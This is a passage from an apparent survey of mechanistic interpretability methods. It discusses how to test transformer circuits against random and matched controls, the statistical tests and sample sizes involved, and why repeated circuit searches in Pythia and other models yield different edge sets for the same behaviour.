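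McGrath and colleagues frame the same problem as a question about responsibility, and suggest that theories of actual causation could help. Philosophers have long discussed cases in which one person breaks a window that someone else would have broken a moment later. The first person caused the damage, although the window would have broken anyway. Direct effects capture this kind of causation in a model because measuring them involves holding later parts at their values from the intact run, which prevents the backup from responding.

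This reasoning applies only to backups that are silent in the intact model. In the OR gate, a and b are both active in the clean run and nothing distinguishes them, so a circuit with only one of them leaves out half of what the model is doing. Such parallel paths belong in the circuit on either view, even though the circuit is then no longer locally minimal. For silent backups, the better choice depends on the claim. An account of how GPT-2 small normally names Mary can leave them out, provided the omission is stated. A claim that the model can't name Mary without the name movers must include the backups, and the 5% drop shows that this claim is false.

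## Testing a circuit against random and matched controls

Ablating a component can look harmless if a backup takes over its function, even when the model depends on that function. Ablation can also make components look specific to a task when they aren't, because removing almost any large part of a network makes it worse at almost everything. If a researcher ablates 26 heads and the model stops naming the right person, those heads may perform the task, or the model may be too damaged to write a coherent sentence. To tell which, the researcher needs to measure how much removing 26 other heads harms the task, and how much removing the original 26 harms other tasks.

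In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned comparisons of the first kind into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were known circuits in compiled transformers, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. The other four were circuits for induction, docstring completion, IOI and greater-than.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher assumes is true until the data make it implausible. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.05.

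### Three strict tests

The three strict tests presume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it. A circuit passes if the null hypothesis survives, so a test with little data is easy to pass. (The caption to the paper's table of verdicts describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which for these tests would be a failure.)

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model, one input at a time. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher, not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails. The test also doesn't work for a perfect circuit, which ties with the model on every input, so Shi and colleagues passed the two compiled circuits without running it.

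The independence test knocks the circuit out of the model and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the original model's scores. The null hypothesis is that they are unrelated. The test measures the relation with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear as well as linear relations. It then shuffles the model's scores across inputs many times, recomputing the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the unshuffled scores.

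A circuit can fail this test even if the damaged model is useless at the task. For example, rare names might lower the logit difference in both the intact model and the damaged one. The two sets of scores would then be related, even though the damaged model could no longer tell the names apart.

The minimality test looks for idle edges. It measures the effect of removing an edge e from the circuit C as the average change in score,

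δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|.

Judging whether removing an edge has a large effect requires a comparison with edges that don't matter, and nobody knows in advance which edges those are. Shi and colleagues created some by adding a random path from input to output to the circuit, which they call inflating it. They then removed one of the added edges, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis for each edge in the circuit is that its effect exceeds those of more than 90% of the added edges. Rejecting this hypothesis marks the edge as unnecessary.

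Testing many edges will produce some false alarms by chance, so the minimality test uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges tested. For the 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit, the threshold becomes about 0.00005. The correction has little effect when there are 10,000 randomly added reference edges. By a normal approximation, the test marks an IOI edge as unnecessary if it has a larger effect than fewer than about 89% of the reference edges. An edge with a larger effect than 85% of them would therefore count as unnecessary, even though it matters more than most of them.

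### Two tests against random circuits

The other two tests start from the opposite assumption, that the circuit is no better than random circuits, and the circuit passes only if it outperforms them. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random walks through the graph, from the embeddings to the logits, until it had the required number of edges.

The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the candidate beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. For partial necessity, it is that knocking out the candidate does more harm than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Each test compared the candidate with 100 random circuits, so rejecting the null hypothesis required the candidate to win at least 96 comparisons.

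Researchers can make these tests harder by using larger random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2 small's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges.

Outperforming a much larger random circuit shows that a candidate circuit isn't a lucky draw, which is a much weaker claim than that it is sufficient. If edges were drawn independently, a random circuit with 90% of the edges would contain all 262 edges of the greater-than circuit with a probability of 0.9²⁶², or about one in a trillion. Random walks don't draw edges independently, but a large random circuit will still usually lack something important.

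### Verdicts on six circuits

For the equivalence test, the table gives the share of inputs on which the circuit did better than the model. For the independence test, it gives the p-value.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to knock out than random edges outside the circuit | Worse to knock out than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, reversal | pass | pass (1.00) | pass | not reported | not reported |
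| Compiled, proportion | pass | pass (1.00) | pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.67) | pass | yes | yes |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass | yes | no |
| IOI | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail | yes | yes |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (below 0.001) | fail | yes | yes |

The induction circuit came closest to the ideal, but the fact that it passed the independence test is weak evidence. Its dataset had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

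The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful for a different reason. The main text lists it as a pass, but an appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits passed. The appendix also says that fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from the added edges. According to the main text, the added edges had almost no effect in this small model, so an edge could have a larger effect than they did and still contribute very little.

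In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues measured the idle edges directly by removing edges from each circuit cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges (roughly 130) did not reduce its faithfulness, and removing about a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges (roughly 200) changed its faithfulness little. These results are more informative about minimality than the edge-by-edge test because they show that many edges can be removed together. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as more edges were removed, which the paper links to components such as the negative name movers.

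### When removing everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues also increased the size of the random circuits to see how large they had to be before knocking one out did more harm than knocking out the candidate circuit. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone.

This happened only when the removed edges took their values from a corrupted prompt. When every edge carries its corrupted value, the model produces its normal output on the corrupted prompt. In these IOI tests, the corrupted prompt contained neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between them should be near zero. Knocking out only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, a combination that no real text produces. If the rest of the model then gives "John" the higher logit, the logit difference becomes negative, which is further from the original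 than zero is.

Shi and colleagues attribute the anomaly to dataset artifacts and conclude that a knockout score isn't enough to judge a circuit. With zero ablation, the anomaly disappeared and larger random knockouts did steadily more harm relative to the candidate circuit.

A knockout score measures how far the output has moved from the original, not how much of the mechanism is gone. A very high score may mean that the remaining parts are pushing the output away from the right answer. Researchers can check for this by ablating the whole model with the same replacement values. If knocking out the circuit does more harm than that, missing information alone can't explain the extra harm.

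### Necessary for one task or for every task

Random circuits are a crude control because they may contain different kinds of parts from the candidate. Removing ten MLP blocks will usually do far more harm than removing ten attention heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani used a matched control, a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same number of each type. They define the necessity of a circuit as

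(accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% with only the control removed and 25% with only the circuit removed, the necessity is (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.5. The 20 points lost by removing the control count as general damage.

Li and Subramani studied five models of about two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge versions of a set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest EAP-IG or RelP scores. The task's circuit was made up of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated this circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

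They ran all of this twice, once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

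In EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks, the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and removing them does much more harm than removing the control. But the circuits show little specificity to their tasks, with a specificity gap of only 0.7 points. This gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated instead. Removing the circuit for addition, for example, typically harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did.

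These circuits were necessary for their tasks largely because they were necessary for every task. The gap stayed small with mean ablation, at 1.6 points, so zero ablation wasn't the reason it was small. A matched control can't detect this general necessity, because it compares different parts on the same task. Showing that a circuit performs a particular behaviour also requires comparing different tasks with the same parts removed.

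In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text token, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Across the models, ablating the parts that two circuits had in common usually did the most harm. The exception was addition, where ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

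Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of the overlap, that a model may reuse general-purpose operations, such as retrieving an item from the context, which could help it generalise. The shared parts would then be worth studying in their own right, though they still wouldn't explain what sets one task apart. Li and Subramani criticise earlier work for treating shared heads as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks needed them too.

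### When no matched control exists

The necessity scores for some of these circuits are less reliable than the formula suggests, because the circuits contained nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit included all 28 blocks, leaving none for a control. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit must have contained at least 22 of the 26 blocks, because the circuits for individual prompts averaged 23.7. That left at most four for a control. Any control for these circuits therefore had a different mix of component types, and part of the measured necessity may reflect that removing MLP blocks does more harm than removing other components.

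The same problem affects overlap between circuits. In the two Gemma models, the circuits of different tasks shared 83% and 88% of their combined parts. Two circuits that each contain 23 blocks chosen at random from 26 would share about 79% on average. Most of the overlap therefore comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks in these models, and only a little from which blocks it selected.

RelP had the opposite problem. Its circuits generally contained more heads and fewer blocks, which left more blocks available for the control. This may be one reason their average necessity was only 0.11, since knocking out a control that contains important blocks also does a lot of damage. Reporting only the difference between the two knockouts hides this, so researchers should report the control's own effect too.

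The two methods also selected different parts. For the same task, their circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had an index of 0.16. A claim that a head is necessary because it belongs to "the circuit" can therefore depend heavily on which method was used to find the circuit.

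### Neurons that matter for one task

Neuron circuits had the opposite strengths. Ablating the neurons in a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than ablating those in another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task circuit. Under a stricter rule, which required a neuron to be selected for at least 85% of prompts, almost none qualified. A circuit like this can be important for a task without describing how the model handles most of the task's examples.

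Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. The feature circuits were about as necessary and specific as the neuron circuits, with about a tenth as many parts. The average share of parts that recurred across prompts rose from 9% for neurons to 17% for features, mostly because of addition, but stayed far below the share for heads and blocks.

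On IOI, ablating the shared circuit, meaning the features that recurred across prompts, left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. The second ablation had no control, so some of that drop may be general damage to the model.

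Necessity can also be low because the model does little better than guessing on the task. Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of the new Boolean logic questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. No knockout could have lowered that score much, so the low necessity for this task is not evidence for or against the circuit.

### A knockout that spared related tasks

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a more selective circuit in an eight-layer transformer with 75% of its weights held at zero. They trained the model to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, needed one rule. Others, such as proving "(p and q) or r", combined rules.

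In one experiment, researchers removed from each combined task's circuit the parts that were absent from the circuits of the single rules it used. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The single-rule tasks are a good comparison because they use the same format and many of the same steps, so a model too damaged to write a proof would have failed them too.

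The effect was uneven, and accuracy on the least affected combined task was still 94%. When Sheng and Fu compared smaller subsets of these extra parts with other parts of the same type, layer and approximate score, which subset was more selective depended on the task. The full knockout therefore shows that the extra parts as a group matter more for combining rules than for applying one, but it doesn't show this for each part.

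### Twenty edges and animacy

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a physical cause. They subtracted the average logit of about 450 nouns for lifeless things from that of about 450 nouns for people.

They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that restored 85% of the difference between the two prompts. They also checked whether replacing any 20 important edges with their values on the other prompt would do as much damage as replacing the top 20. For this they tried successive groups of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, and 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The last two columns give the results for the most damaging group and the most damaging random set.

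| Model | Edges in sufficient circuit | Faithfulness without top 20 | Without worst group of neighbours | Without worst random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

This is a demanding control because the comparison edges also scored highly for the task. Random edges matched by type and layer would have been a weaker control, and the study reports that removing them had little effect. The top 20 edges matter more for this behaviour than others of nearly the same rank.

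The counts of 20 edges and several thousand are consistent, because one cut can break a process that takes many steps to reproduce.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle also searched for a backup circuit by removing the 20 edges and running the discovery method again. No circuit in the remaining graph had a faithfulness above 0.06. This result adds little to the knockout, which had already shown that all the other edges together could barely perform the task.

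The controls compare the 20 edges with other edges, but the study doesn't test how removing the 20 affects performance on an unrelated task. The results therefore support the claim that a small set of edges is necessary for the behaviour, but don't yet show that the set is specific to it. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP block, and the two prompts differ only in the verb. Replacing this edge's value may simply give later layers information about the wrong verb. The model would then also fail at any other task that depends on the verb, even one unrelated to animacy.

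### Searching a network that has learned nothing

The controls so far test a circuit that has already been found, but another control tests the search method by running it on a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which several interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of tests.

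To test a circuit against random controls, a researcher runs the same search on B random networks and counts how many give a result at least as good as the trained model's. If none does, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for p < 0.05. For narrower questions, the control can be a partly trained version of the model, or the trained model with one block randomised to test whether the result depends on that block.

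*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing ones to what it recommends. Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the trained model shows whether the chosen edges are special, while running the search on a random network shows whether it would have found a special-looking circuit anyway.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Small differences between a circuit and its control can also be noise. For any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the average over n independent prompts is within

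√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, this margin is 9.6 percentage points. The bound holds in the worst case, and the real error is often smaller. Averaging over tasks and models reduces it further, as in the gap of 0.7 points above. But a difference of a few points for one circuit in one model, measured on 200 prompts, shows very little.

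Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that this bound is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. A researcher who checks the result every 50 prompts and stops when it looks good has more chances to be misled. A simple bound that stays valid however often the researcher checks has a margin of about 19 points at 200 prompts, twice as wide as the fixed-n margin. Asiaee also gives a method that adapts to how much the scores vary, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

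When a researcher tries many circuits and reports the one with the largest effect, part of that effect will be luck. Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts removes this bias. If several circuits are still candidates, the researcher also has to correct for the number of tests, as Shi and colleagues did for edges.

### What a report of a necessity test should contain

A reader can judge a claim of necessity only if the report gives the following:

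- The exact parts removed, whether singly or together, and the values that replaced them.
- The rule that selected the circuit, including its threshold and how it broke ties. Sheng and Fu found that the top ten attention heads of two models overlapped by 0.67 when tied heads kept their numerical order, but by only 0.03 when the order of ties was random.
- The score of the intact model, the score by guessing, and the score with everything ablated. Without these, a reader can't recognise a task that the model never learned or a knockout that does more harm than removing the whole model.
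- The way the control parts were drawn, what they match (number, type, layer or rank), how many candidates were available, and the damage that removing them did.
- The effect of the same knockout on at least one unrelated task and, if possible, on a closely related one. The report should also say how much knocking out other tasks' circuits harms the task in question.
- The number of prompts, a confidence interval, the number of circuits or edges tested, and whether the researcher could stop early. The prompts should be different from those used to find the circuit.
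- For any test that a circuit passes because no difference was found, the smallest difference that the test could reliably have detected.

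## Repeating the search: different circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit in the same model can pass all the tests described so far, so a researcher who reports "the" circuit for a behaviour may have reported only the one the search happened to find. To check, the researcher can list every possible circuit, which works only in tiny networks, or repeat the search on new prompts.

### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

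Bayat Makou and colleagues credit Méloux and co-authors with the most systematic attempt to list all the valid explanations of a network's behaviour, a 2025 study of small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. Méloux and co-authors searched for circuits that reproduced the network without error, then tried to identify the algorithm each one implements. They also started from algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Several circuits reproduced the network perfectly, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

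One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron is active unless both inputs are 0. It computes OR if high activity stands for 1, and NOR if low activity does. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) calls the source of a behaviour in such cases non-identifiable, meaning that the tests can't single it out.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses stricter tests to try to choose between rival circuits. It studies a network that computes the XOR of two bits with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network's ten connections form only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can check them all, and several of these circuits give the right answer on all four inputs. The post scores those circuits on the four tests that Miller and colleagues set out: restoring the circuit (sufficiency), corrupting it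 (necessity), restoring everything outside it (completeness) and corrupting everything outside it (independence).

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but one set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence. A likely reason is that the clean values of a restored circuit's last neurons may already contain the answer, as in the Nobel example. The tests that change the rest of the network don't allow this shortcut.

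The tests picked out one set of neurons, but several ways of connecting those neurons tied on every score. The post suggests that tests on activations may have reached their limit here, and describes a plan to study the network's weights instead. That may be premature, because changing the value on one connection at a time is also a test on activations, and it might distinguish circuits that differ only in their connections.

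### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search instead. Each of their prompts has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model must continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with others, so there is no pattern to continue.

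The rule is the same whichever words appear, and the experiment varied only how common the words were in the Pythia models' training text. Each of the four frequency bands had 703 lowercase words, with matching word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues made three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 hours of GPU time. The researchers chose ACDC's threshold once for each model, on the control condition, so differences between bands can't come from different thresholds.

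The circuits passed the usual checks. Each one outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one of 225 prompts right.

In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index, averaged over pairs of circuits. A model's universal core is the set of edges that appear in all five conditions.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands | Share of circuit accuracy from universal core alone |
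|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.366 share about 54% of their edges. A researcher who ran the search once on rare words and once on common words in Pythia-1.4B would therefore find circuits that differ in almost half their edges. The circuit for rare words would probably also be larger, since circuits for rare words kept 3.2% of the model's edges on average and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. The researcher might naturally conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

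When the search is repeated in Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same word-frequency band share about 56% of their edges, so most of the difference between circuits appears even when word frequency stays the same. The band does have a small effect on which edges ACDC selects, and the confidence interval excludes zero in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but don't seem to work differently.

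### Testing circuits on the other bands

The best evidence for this is that circuits do almost as well on other bands as on their own, with average differences of one to three percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much a circuit's other edges add to the accuracy of the universal core. They define transfer efficiency as

(average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the band the edges came from).

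It ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point.

The paper says the added edges are those found in only one condition, but its numbers don't fit this. In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the universal core and the complete circuit. The paper also reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to be all those outside the universal core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. If so, transfer efficiency is another measure of how well complete circuits transfer, and it doesn't show that edges specific to rare words also help with common ones.

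The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on the two bands of more common words, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That explanation doesn't require a separate mechanism for rare words, but it means a circuit found on easy prompts may omit edges that harder prompts need.

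The advantage for a circuit's own band was small, at 1.6 to 2.9 points, but statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that it comes from resampling ablation, since it disappears with zero ablation. However, zero ablation almost destroys the circuits in the three largest models, and the added edges then raise accuracy by less than half a point, which leaves hardly any room for a difference. With mean ablation the circuits worked better, and the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with resampling ablation but not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

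### The edges that most circuits share

The universal core did badly in the larger models, reaching only 14% of the complete circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Bayat Makou and colleagues then kept the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, rather than only those found in all five. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this majority core closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the complete circuit.

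An OR gate shows why the two rules can give such different results. Suppose either of two edges is enough, and the search keeps one at random each time. The chance that it keeps the same edge in all five conditions is 1 in 16, so the universal core will usually contain neither. But one of the two must appear in at least three of the five conditions, so the majority core always contains exactly one. If larger models have more interchangeable edges like these, the universal core will leave out more of what the circuit needs.

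The universal core contains the heads that researchers associate with copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before, and induction heads use that record to find the earlier pattern and copy what followed. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the target word have edges in the universal core. Edges found in only one condition are much less stable, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three repeats.

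EAP-IG gives similar results, although its circuits share only some of their edges with ACDC's (Jaccard index 0.28 to 0.60). EAP-IG circuits did at most 4.6 points better on their own band across all models and circuit sizes tested. EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to reproduce at least half of the model's accuracy.

### Swapping internal states between prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models with interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. If the output changes to the first prompt's target, the inserted state contains the answer in a form that the rest of the model can use. The output changed in this way in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models, and using prompts from different bands changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

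These rates come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and the third from last in the two largest models. By then, the stream at the last position may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms that write the answer in the same form would also pass the test. So the result shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the mechanism that produces it.

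Bayat Makou and colleagues did find one real difference between the bands. When they read the residual stream after each layer as if it were the model's final output, the prediction settled about 78% to 90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They don't know why predictions for rare words settle later.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, can hide all this variation. It keeps every outgoing edge of a node if the circuit includes any of them, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit.

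Source-level evaluation can be very lenient. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges from 409 nodes (384 heads, 24 MLP blocks and the input). A circuit with one arbitrary edge from each node would contain only 0.5% of the edges, but source-level evaluation would ablate nothing, so the circuit would match the model perfectly. The method also can't distinguish two circuits with different edges from the same nodes, so a search that selects different edges each time can look stable.

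On the universal core of Pythia-1.4B, accuracy is about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation. This difference of 85 percentage points is the largest in the study, and the smallest is 22 points, in Pythia-70M. The universal core is deliberately incomplete, and the effect on ordinary circuits must be smaller. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B already average 88% with edge-level evaluation, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

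### Two mechanisms that the tests could tell apart

A study that finds no difference between mechanisms needs evidence that its method would have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

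Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers had therefore confirmed, before running any circuit search, that these six models had two separate mechanisms.

The search and transfer tests distinguished the mechanisms in all six cases. Repeated searches for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789. Searches on different rules averaged 0.211, where chance would give about 0.141. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between prompt sets for the same rule. When tested on the other rule, they chose the right answer over the other rule's answer only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The average transfer efficiency was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the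 other.

The control used an easy case, since one mechanism depends mainly on heads and the other on MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the tests would distinguish two mechanisms that use similar heads in different ways, or mechanisms that compete in an ordinary language model.

The same tests would help studies that treat differences between circuits as differences in processing. Sun compared edge scores for 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b, defined by the number of digits in each operand. Problems with a longer first number formed a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points, which makes a real difference in processing more plausible here than for the frequency bands. But Sun didn't test whether circuits from one group work on the other, so the differences in edge scores alone can't show that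 the model uses separate mechanisms.

### A second task, and limits of the study

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on subject–verb agreement. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject from one of the frequency bands when a nearer noun had the opposite number. This gave another 75 circuits. In the three bands with matched word lengths, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within one band, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. In one model, Pythia-410M, circuits performed better on their own band by a statistically significant 1.9 points.

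The majority core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and the universal core did much worse. But circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. In four of the five models, circuits from common words now transferred better to rarer words than circuits from rarer words did to common ones. The earlier asymmetry may therefore be specific to the copying task.

The copying study had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed smaller ones. It also made one decision per edge for the whole prompt, so if rare and common words use the same edge at different positions, that edge counts as shared. The study cannot detect differences between features inside a single head or MLP block either.

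### One mechanism, or a search that can't decide?

The 75 circuits may well be rough copies of one mechanism. They share the heads known to perform copying, and the edges that differ between them are mostly marginal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by their EAP-IG scores, 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of that size. Small changes in the prompts could therefore determine whether ACDC keeps these edges.

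The knockouts are also evidence against completely separate routes. Removing any of the 75 circuits eliminated copying almost completely. If the model had two routes with no edges in common, removing a circuit that follows one of them should have left the other working. Each circuit must therefore include at least one edge from every working route, assuming that restoring clean edges never breaks a working circuit. The XOR example showed that this assumption can be false.

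The other reading is that the search doesn't determine a mechanism. The transfer tests compare answers, and different computations can produce the same answers, as they did in the Boolean networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support two causes of the variation: an unstable search and the existence of several minimal circuits. They consider it unproven that the model also has several independent pathways. Testing this would require ablating multiple circuits. They also cite work by Franco and colleagues on IOI, in which the same heads carried different signals for different sentence templates, so even identical circuits may perform different computations.

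The evidence supports the claim that these models copy using previous-token and induction heads, because those heads keep appearing in circuits that otherwise differ. It doesn't support the more detailed claim that the model copies through a particular list of edges, because another run would give a different list that works about as well.

### Repeating the search and taking a vote

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times on independent prompts, or at least five times for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges found in most runs. They report that combining three runs raised accuracy by about five points. In the text they describe the combined circuit as a majority vote, but in a summary table they describe it as the union of the circuits, which would be larger and so more likely to score well.

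A vote can also discard something the behaviour needs. Suppose the behaviour needs any one of three interchangeable edges, and each run keeps one at random. Three runs will keep three different edges 22% of the time, leaving none of them in the majority core. With ten interchangeable edges, this happens 72% of the time. Researchers should therefore test the majority core for faithfulness like any other circuit, and look for groups of edges that replace one another from run to run. A vote also doesn't remove idle edges that the search selects consistently. In the agreement task, majority cores had 28 to 367 edges, while individual circuits averaged 30 to 386, so voting made the circuits more stable but not much smaller.

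Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the vote into a formal guarantee. Their method makes 1,000 reduced datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p, and runs the search on all of them. An edge enters the circuit if the probability of selecting it is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. It is certified as outside the circuit if that probability is below 1 − τ, and otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out. The guarantee covers any r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

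pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

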